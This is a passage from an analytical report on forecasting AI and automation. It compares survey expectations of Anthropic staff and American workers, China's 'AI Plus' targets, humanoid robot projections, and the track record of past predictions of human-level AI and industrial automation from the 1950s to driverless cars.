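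If that is right, it matters for the 2035 question, because even proof that AGI will arrive in 2030 wouldn't bring experts much closer to agreeing on what industry will do with it. But the decomposition may overstate the point, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could agree about 2030 and still disagree about how much AI will improve over the following 20 years. Within a scenario, that disagreement would appear to be about economic effects, although it is about the pace of AI progress.

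The scenarios are also broad. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that the slow scenario in LEAP, which resembles the one Karger and colleagues used, already describes something close to AGI. That seems exaggerated for industry, since the factory systems in LEAP's slow scenario perform only specific, repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. But if some respondents chose "slow" only as the closest match, the survey understates disagreement about capability.

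### Anthropic's staff and American workers

In Anthropic's August 2026 survey, people differed widely on what AI will do to their own jobs. Some of the figures below come from Sacher and colleagues' report, while the sample sizes, average shares of work time and growth figures come from a Korean summary of it, Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
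|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their work time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Find that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Growth in US GDP in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

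The questions about people's own work are about what AI will be *able* to do, so even the staff's answers aren't forecasts that employers will hand the work to AI. The questions don't mention AGI either, but an AI system that could do 80% of most people's jobs would come close to many definitions of it.

The gap may exist because Anthropic's staff know more about AI than the public does, since they use the newest systems every day and see what is coming next. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at the company now log six times as many working hours as its employees. Park notes that the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, so if the staff do know something that the public doesn't, it is probably how quickly the systems are improving and how much time they can save.

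Selection could matter just as much, because the staff's work suits AI unusually well and people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. A similar pattern appears among Anthropic's customers, most of whom have no stake in the company. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the customers who delegate most fully to Claude also expect AI's share of their work to grow over the next year. Using AI heavily may convince people of its potential, or people with easily automated jobs may use it more.

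The customer survey is also easy to overstate. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that, of about 9,700 users, some 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and about 4% thought it could do their entire job. The headline is true only if everyone in the 30–60% group is counted as saying AI can handle half their work.

The staff may have a financial interest too, if they own shares in the company or expect to. They were answering an internal poll, not making a sales pitch, but a financial interest can bias even sincere forecasts. The LEAP results count against financial interest as the main explanation. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts, and only 7.8% of the comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, about what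 chance would produce. Karger and colleagues also found only small differences between their groups, including one made up of employees of leading AI companies.

The kind of work people do and their daily experience of AI therefore look more important than financial interest. A better test would compare Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere who use the same tools as heavily. If the two groups' answers matched, financial interest would explain little.

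The growth figures in the table deserve more suspicion. The researchers calculated the 17.1% figure by putting each person's answers about AI into Anthropic's economic model, so nobody in the survey actually predicted it. When Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth, the median was 2.5% for both the public and employees of AI companies. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap, although the two surveys had different respondents and AI had improved between them.

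### China's targets

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It calls for the use of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Industry is one of the plan's six priority areas.

Those percentages are far above anything the LEAP experts predicted for the United States, but they are government targets, not forecasts. They also measure something much easier to achieve, since the plan's smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables. The plan doesn't specify whether the 70% refers to people, households or firms. None of the targets requires AGI, and China could meet the 70% target largely through consumers replacing their phones, even if few factories used an AI agent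 in production.

A government can do a lot to meet its own target, however. It can subsidize purchases, order state-owned firms to adopt AI and reward local officials for high figures, although such rewards also encourage overcounting. In humanoid robots, China already combines state support with a large industrial base. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here’s why* (2025) counts 5,688 Chinese patents over five years, almost four times the American total. The AI Plus plan is therefore a reason to expect faster adoption in China than elsewhere, but the 90% target shouldn't go into a forecast without adjustment.

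### General-purpose robots

A factory can't use AI for most of its manual work without machines to carry it out. Conventional industrial robots are already common in some industries, and Deloitte predicted that about 5.5 million would be in place worldwide by 2026. But engineers usually set them up for a particular task, so forecasts for humanoids and other robots that can switch between jobs matter more here.

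In September 2026, Goldman Sachs tripled its forecast of humanoid robot production for 2030. It expects manufacturers to make about 6.5 million by 2035, in a market worth $138 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*. It is unclear whether the 6.5 million is one year's output or the cumulative total. If it is the total and all of them went to factories, industry would have only slightly more humanoids than it has conventional robots today. Large manufacturers could also buy most of them, which would keep the share of firms using them low.

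Other forecasts put most of the growth after 2035. McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines* places it mainly between 2035 and 2040. The market research firm Berg Insight predicts shipments of 26 million humanoid robots a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, but Fortune (2026) notes that the bank acknowledges technological, regulatory and economic hurdles.

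None of these companies is mainly a robot maker, so their forecasts are more credible than a manufacturer's. But they all still have some reason to predict a boom. Banks earn fees when investors put money into a growing industry, consultants sell advice on new technology, and market research firms sell reports about it. Given these incentives, it is more striking that several expect most of the boom to come after 2035.

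Even commercial forecasters are cautious about the near term. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expected only a few humanoid robots to do paid work that year. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue report*, the research firm Interact Analysis expects factories and warehouses to adopt them first because these settings are orderly, but it considers the core technology immature.

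Forecasters with less at stake are fairly optimistic about price. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*, 112 people on the forecasting site gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. But a robot that cheap may still be unable to do a shift's work. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoids as still experimental, with limited speed and immature dexterity.

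Even if AI made robots skilled enough for most manual work, production could limit how quickly industry adopts them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast output could grow if robots suddenly gained that skill. It bases its estimates on past expansions of production, the time it takes to build a factory and the supply of components. Demand would be almost unlimited, but robots can't be copied like software, so companies would still have to build factories and supply parts. If AGI arrived in 2033, robot makers would have about two years to expand before the end of 2035. Industry would probably use AGI first for desk work, while much of the factory floor stayed as it was.

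## How have past predictions of human-level AI fared?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the well-known predictions whose dates have passed were too early. This record is more limited than it looks, though skeptics often cite it as a reason to expect today's forecasts to fail too. A few prominent people made most of the famous early predictions, many later ones are not yet due, and the best-known study of such predictions contained a serious error.

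### The famous predictions

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces many of the early predictions to their original sources. The table adds some often-cited later predictions.

| Forecaster | What would exist | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer that fools 30% of questioners in a five-minute conversation | about 2000 | Missed, though chatbots can do it now |
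| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer that is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | A substantial solution to the problem of creating AI | within a generation | Missed |
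| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, if he said it |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI, once computers match the brain's power | 2010 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not yet due |
| Ray Kurzweil, repeatedly | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Arguably met already, depending on the version of the test |

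Turing's prediction and Simon's chess prediction each concerned a single ability, and both came true long after the predicted date. In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no year for that, so it can't be scored.

Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* and many other accounts date it to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

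That context seems to soften the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest even if machines could do every job, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave him the typing. Simon was therefore probably making the bold technical claim, and it was wrong. But he didn't expect industry to automate everything by 1980, since he distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for.

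The 1970 quotation attributed to Minsky is much less reliable. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also contains obvious mistakes: it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as fit to explore the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

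Minsky later recalled having agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that AI might take anywhere from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. McCarthy was giving a range of five to 500 years by 1972. The *Life* quotation shouldn't count as a failed prediction by Minsky, but he did make an overoptimistic one in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

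I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, revised his prediction several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, meaning it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and in 1970 he predicted 1994, give or take ten years.

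Moravec, a roboticist, projected the growth in computing power forward to the point where it would match his estimate of the human brain's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* that such an argument gives a date for AI only if AI needs no new ideas, and that the people who make it often don't show this.

### Was everyone in early AI overconfident?

Muehlhauser found real optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and about 1973, but the famous statements come from a handful of people, and most early AI publications contain no estimate of when it would arrive. The popular story that the whole field expected thinking machines within a couple of decades is therefore overstated.

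Some prominent people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers, but he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use, and Muehlhauser judges it largely correct.

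The boom of the early 1980s doesn't fit the story well either. Companies were excited about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that excessive expectations could end in a collapse.

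Still, Shannon was the only AI scientist of the early 1960s whom Muehlhauser could identify as skeptical. Researchers who published no date may have been cautious, or they may have agreed with Simon and seen no reason to say so in print. The optimists included several of the field's founders, so an outsider who asked the leading experts in 1960 would probably have heard a date that was much too early.

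Better evidence comes from a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022.

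Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this was a longer wait than the respondents in almost all later surveys expected. She also points out that the poll recorded 63 answers to the question, while the main collection of AI predictions contains only 11 others from before 1980. The poll offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 may have had 35 in mind. It also came 16 years after Dartmouth, when the field had already had some disappointments, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

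By 1972, most researchers in the field no longer expected human-level AI within 20 years. If AGI arrived in 2026, as Jensen Huang has said, the median respondent's prediction was off by only four years.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2013

After Michie's poll, nobody seems to have surveyed the question again until 2005. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists most of the results below. The figures for the last four groups come from Müller and Bostrom's own surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

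| Year | Who answered | Number | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists (Michie) | 67 | 2022 |
| 2005 | Contributors to reports on emerging technology | 26 | 2085 |
| 2006 | Attendees of a conference for Dartmouth's 50th anniversary | 123 | after 2056 |
| 2007 | People contacted by an AGI enthusiast | 888 | 2030–2050 |
| 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 | 2040 |
| 2011 | Attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 2050 |
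| 2011–12 | People interviewed online by Alexander Kruel | 37 | 2035 |
| 2012 | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| 2012 | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| 2013 | Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |
| 2013 | The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |

From 2009 on, the dates are the years by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Respondents to the earlier surveys each made a single prediction.

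The definitions also vary, from passing the Turing test to simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier target than AI Impacts' definition. Across their four survey groups combined, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

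Many of the samples were small and came from conferences that attract people who take AGI seriously. Only 10% of the Greek association's members and 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied. At the Dartmouth anniversary, by contrast, 41% of those who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

Surveys don't support the common joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In the 40 years between Michie's poll and Müller and Bostrom's, the median date moved only 18 years later, from 2022 to 2040, and the expected wait fell from 50 years to about 28. The polls differ too much in respondents and definitions for the exact figures to mean much, but researchers clearly weren't repeating one number. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys up to that time and found that none gave an aggregate date before 2030.

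### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The belief that AI is always about 20 years away comes largely from work by Armstrong and Sotala. They used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, made from 1950 onward. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered these from the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Of the 257 statements, 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

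Few of the 95 predictions gave a clear year, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" date. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032. If someone named the year by which AI was 50% likely, he used that. He counted a survey as one prediction, with the date of its median respondent. When people predicted something below or above human level, such as superintelligence, he used their date unchanged. He had to use judgment for phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline or a range starting on the date of the prediction.

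These choices can matter a lot. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of two people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean about the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their dates 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala then divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. They reported four main findings:

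- Experts disagreed widely, and gaps of 50 years between their dates were common.
- Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead of the year in which people made them. This range held 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%).
- Experts' predictions looked almost the same as non-experts'.
- Both looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

They concluded that experts had no evident skill at predicting when AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. Research on expertise had led them to expect this. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI for 2035 may wait decades to find out.

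The cluster is real in their data but easy to exaggerate, because about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it. *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post on the same data, also notes that many skeptics in the first decades of computing said AI was impossible. Their claims gave no date to plot, so graphs of early predictions leave them out and make the period look more optimistic than it was.

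### The mistake about experts

Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found an error that undermined the comparison of experts with non-experts. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had one for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and 62 entries in it were labeled "expert authority", exactly the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts.

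As a result, an AI researcher who gave a reasoned argument could count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was classed as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, which made the groups look alike.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He argued that the broader conclusion still stood, because experts disagree with one another, many of their predictions have failed, and research on expertise gives little reason to expect them to be good at this task. That seems fair, although none of these points shows that experts predict no better than other people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding without mentioning the error.

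The predictions did differ by occupation when Armstrong regrouped them. About 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group put it more than 75 years away. Each group is small, and a difference between groups doesn't show which one is right.

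AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and adding missing ones, which left 65 predictions. In this version, all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck was less than 2%, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. However, forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits.

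#### Do forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes?

Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, called this the Maes–Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, a researcher who compared the years in which forecasters expected people to be able to upload their minds to computers with the years in which those forecasters would turn 70. The dates reportedly matched, but nobody kept the data.

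Predictions of human-level AI don't fit the theory that forecasters expect it to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory also implies that older people would expect AI much sooner than younger people do, but the correlation between age and expected wait in the cleaned data was −0.017, which is practically zero. Fear of death doesn't seem to determine the dates people predict, though wishful thinking may still affect their forecasts in other ways.

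### "Such predictions have always failed"

This history doesn't support the common claim that predictions of human-level AI have always failed and so the current ones will too, partly because most of the predictions hadn't been tested when people began to say it. In 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had failed and the other 80 were still open. The median date in the cleaned version is in the mid-2030s, so about half of those predictions can't be proved wrong until around the time this report's question is settled.

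The failures we know about are also not a fair sample. People with a surprising date are more likely to announce it, and AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The search may have added to the bias. Muehlhauser points out that MIRI, which commissioned it, had close ties to a circle of futurists who discussed AI on the same mailing lists in the 1990s. That circle supplied 18 of the 65 predictions, and another 23 came from Kruel's interviews, most of which appeared on a website MIRI created.

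This also means the predictions weren't independent. If ten members of a mailing list adopt the same extrapolation of computing power and it proves wrong, their ten failed predictions are evidence of only one bad argument. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a further problem with comparing failed predictions to all predictions, as Armstrong and Sotala did. The predictions that have failed by any given date are disproportionately those with short timelines.

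If failed predictions look just like the full set, forecasters must have changed their habits over time, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Suppose instead that habits had stayed the same, and that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of these nine predictions would have failed. Half of those six would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine.

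Comparing predictions from before and after 2000 is a better test, and their similarity is some evidence against the later ones. But even a sensible forecaster can keep predicting the same wait for decades. If human-level AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 23 years, because 0.97²³ ≈ 0.5. That would be true in 1970 and, if it still hadn't arrived, in 2000.

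The deepest trouble is that human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. Every prediction of a powered airplane for a year before 1903 was wrong, and in 1902 a skeptic could have cited a perfect record of failure. For AGI, the point can be written as

P(all predictions due by now failed | AGI arrives in 2030) = P(all predictions due by now failed | AGI arrives in 2100) = 1

The record of failure is certain in both cases, so by itself it can't make 2100 more likely than 2030.

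Simon and Good predicted human-level AI for 1980 and 1978, so they evidently could not see it coming 20 years ahead. Their mistakes, the wide disagreement among later experts and the lack of feedback are reasons to give little weight to a date that an expert offers without an argument. People predicted that human-level AI was 10 to 20 years away in 1960 and again in 2012, when computers were vastly more powerful, so a prediction at that distance was weak evidence by itself.

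That discount applies to a forecast's date and much less to any evidence behind it. The reliability of a forecast based on measurements of current systems depends on those measurements and the reasoning from them, and Simon's error in 1960 has little bearing on either. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is also much nearer than the 16 to 25 years around which older predictions clustered, so it can be checked fairly soon.

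## How have past predictions of automation in industry fared?

Forecasts of industrial automation are a more useful comparison for 2035 than forecasts of human-level AI, because industry has adopted or rejected many automation technologies since the 1950s and the dates most of those forecasts gave have passed. Forecasters were often right about what engineers would build, but they usually expected ordinary firms to rely on it much sooner than those firms did. A few technologies spread faster than almost anyone expected.

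### RAND's 1964 forecast

In the early 1960s, many Americans thought automation was about to transform work. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recalls that the dean of Washington's cathedral worried about it more than about nuclear war. Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to put dates on such expectations in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an early Delphi survey for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, just over half were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels received four questionnaires about two months apart, and the panels returned an average of 14.5 completed forms per round.

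The automation panel estimated the year by which each of 25 developments had an even chance of happening. Its median forecast was that the automation of office work and services would displace 25% of the workforce by 1975. The median forecast for widespread automatic decision-making at management level in industrial and national planning was 1979, with the middle half of answers ranging from 1977 to 1997. Almost all the panelists thought automation would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval.

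The office forecast was clearly wrong about 1975. Afflictor's *Will The Office Change All That Much?* quotes a magazine article from that year describing the office as the last holdout against automation, little changed since the invention of the typewriter. Even in the 1980s, office computers brought only modest gains in productivity and showed no sign of displacing large numbers of clerks. It is harder to say whether the forecast has come true since. Typing pools have disappeared, but offices hired people for other work, and "displacement" could mean lost tasks, lost jobs or unemployed people.

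The planning forecast has not come true as worded. Companies use software to schedule production and reorder stock, but managers still make most of the larger decisions, and governments don't leave national planning to computers.

#### How late were the predictions?

The slip ratio measures how long something took compared with how long the forecaster expected it to take:

slip ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) / (predicted year − year of forecast)

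For example, in 1964 the RAND panel expected automated searches of legal information by 1978, 14 years later. If these searches became common in about 1995, they took 31 years, so the slip ratio is 31/14 = 2.2.

Gordon and Helmer listed the developments in order of their median dates, so some dates that appear only on a chart can be estimated from neighboring entries. For example, automatic translation with correct grammar and automated rapid transit come between legal searches (1978) and automatic planning (1979). The dates of arrival in the table are judgments, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

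| Development | Median forecast | Plausible date of arrival | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers transmitted to the home and printed there | 2001–2010 | 1996, when major papers were on the web | 0.7–0.9 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1978–1979 | 1983, when Lille opened a driverless metro | 1.3 |
| Automated legal searches | 1978 | 1995 | 2.2 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1978–1979 | 2016, when Google adopted neural translation | about 3.6 |
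| Automatic decision-making in planning | 1979 | not yet | at least 4.1 |

The median ratio for the four developments that have arrived is about 1.8. Adding automatic planning raises it to 2.2. If the office forecast also counts as unfulfilled, its ratio is at least 62/11 = 5.6, and the median for all six is about 2.9. Leaving out developments that haven't happened yet therefore makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it drops their worst misses.

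The choice of date matters just as much. Lawyers could buy a computerized search service, Lexis, in 1973. Using that year instead of 1995 lowers the ratio for legal searches to 9/14, or about 0.6, and the median for the four completed developments to about 1, which means no typical delay. Computerized legal search was available earlier than the panel predicted but became common later. A slip ratio of about 2 is a reasonable rough figure for common use, but a handful of developments can't establish it precisely.

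RAND also looked back at the study in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), which lists language translators among the predictions that came true but doesn't consider that they came decades late. That is fair for judging whether the experts could imagine the future, but a company deciding when to invest needs to know when the technology will arrive.

Other Delphi surveys of the period had similar trouble. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with the contributors to a 1969 survey and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic. Many of the contributors had become disillusioned with the whole project.

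### Industrial robots in the 1980s

The robot maker Unimation installed the first commercial industrial robot in a car factory in 1961. The robot looked impressive on television, but *The American Interest* notes that labor was plentiful and manufacturers avoided expensive, unproven machines. By 1970 Unimation had sold only 200 robots, according to *Programmable Automation Industries*, a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

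Production engineers nevertheless expected whole factories to run automatically before long. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a paper on one of their Delphi surveys. The median forecast was that software to automate and optimize every step in making a part would be in wide use by 1980, and that a central computer would run complete plants by 1985. Baudin notes that smaller computers were already replacing large central ones in industrial control when the paper appeared. The engineers had also paid too little attention to the equipment factories already owned. In 1983, about a third of the machine tools in American factories were at least 20 years old.

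#### Forecasts that started too low and ended too high

The US National Bureau of Standards held workshops on robots in 1977 and 1979, each with 31 researchers, manufacturers and users. Participants in the first workshop predicted a robot market of about $200 million for 1985 (Evans, Albus and Barbera, *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop*, 1978). Those in the second predicted $225 million for 1985 and $780 million for 1990, according to the Bureau.

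The 1985 forecasts were too low. Analysts put American robot sales at about $200 million in 1982 and nearly $240 million in 1983. Inflation explains some of the growth, and a government survey gave a lower figure for 1982, but the market was clearly ahead of the forecasts. Forecasters raised their predictions for 1990 in response. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) collected the main forecasts and added its own. It estimated that the United States had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982.

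| Forecaster | Robots sold in 1990 | Robots in use in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| Smith and Wilson's Delphi survey, 1982 | about 33,000 | 150,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 31,350 | 122,000 |
| Paul Aron, securities analyst | 21,575 | 94,000–95,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, trade association | not given | 75,000–100,000 |
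| Hunt and Hunt | not given | 50,000–100,000 |

Roughly 40,000 robots were actually in use in 1990. Smith and Wilson's panel had predicted almost four times as many, and even the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range was somewhat too high. American industry added about 33,000 robots over the eight years, roughly what the panel expected it to buy in 1990 alone. The US didn't reach 150,000 robots until the mid-2000s, which gives the panel's forecast a slip ratio of about 3.

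The Bureau's 1990 forecast was probably also too high. An increase of 33,000 robots in eight years is about 4,000 a year. At the 1981 average price of about $71,000, a year's robots would have cost around $290 million, far less than the forecast $780 million. The experts had underestimated the early boom and then assumed fast growth would last. The car industry bought most of the robots, so when carmakers cut their orders in the second half of the decade, the whole market suffered.

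Hunt and Hunt came closest partly because they built their forecast up from particular industries and uses, such as welding and painting in car plants. They also checked popular claims with simple arithmetic. One widely quoted forecast was that the country would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which would have meant ten technicians per robot even if there were 150,000 robots. Another forecaster expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers to lose their jobs, many of them before 1990.

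Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University made a longer-range forecast in the same period. They asked 16 companies that used robots which jobs the machines could do. They concluded that robots with a rudimentary sense of sight or touch could theoretically replace 3 million of the country's 8 million factory machine operators, though this would take at least 20 years. They thought it "conceivable" that more advanced robots would replace almost all of the operators by 2025. American factories still employed millions of production workers that year. Hunt and Hunt had objected at the time that the number of workers robots could theoretically replace is a poor guide to what companies will buy by a given date. The same objection applies to forecasts based on which tasks AI can do.

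The market for programmable automation as a whole was even harder to forecast, because analysts disagreed about its size at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that analysts expected it to grow from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990. One consulting firm, using a broader definition, thought the market had already exceeded $24 billion in 1982, so whether a forecast for 1990 proved correct could depend on the definition used.

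### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Muehlhauser notes that people expected the expert systems of the early 1980s to be commercially useful, and that some were. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' orders contained all the right components, and it reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

Other companies found that success hard to repeat. Specialists had to explain their knowledge to programmers, who wrote it down as thousands of rules. Someone had to revise the rules whenever a product or procedure changed. A system could fail badly on a case its rules didn't cover, because it had no general knowledge. In the late 1980s the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the work.

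Industry kept using expert systems, however. Programmers built the same kind of rules into ordinary software for approving loans, diagnosing faults and configuring products, and people stopped calling it AI. So the forecast of a large new industry failed, but a good part of the technology became routine. Something similar could happen with AGI, and a survey that asked about it by name would then miss some of its use.

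In 1982 Japan's government began a more ambitious effort, the Fifth Generation project. Over ten years, it aimed to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, use many processors at once, and communicate with people in ordinary language. It cost roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel computers and software for them, but hardly any companies wanted the machines. By then, ordinary computers had become much faster, and they ran the programs that companies already owned.

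ChatGPT achieved the project's goal of conversation in ordinary language in 2022, using a very different method. This took 40 years from the project's start instead of ten, a slip ratio of 4. The planners were right that people would want a machine they could talk to, but they chose the technology too early. The researchers met many of their technical goals, but industry gained little from the project in the 1990s.

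### Driverless vehicles

Predictions about driverless cars followed a much more convincing demonstration. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford University won a race across more than 130 miles of desert, and Google began testing cars on public roads in 2009. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

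Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the most generous test, Brin's forecast came true after eight years instead of five, a slip ratio of 1.6. Ford never launched its car, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company that was developing the technology. Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020.

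In 2026, driverless taxis are an ordinary paid service in some cities, but most people still can't use one where they live. The people who promised that driverless cars would arrive around 2020 were nearly right about when the first service would start, but they expected it to be widely available many years too soon.

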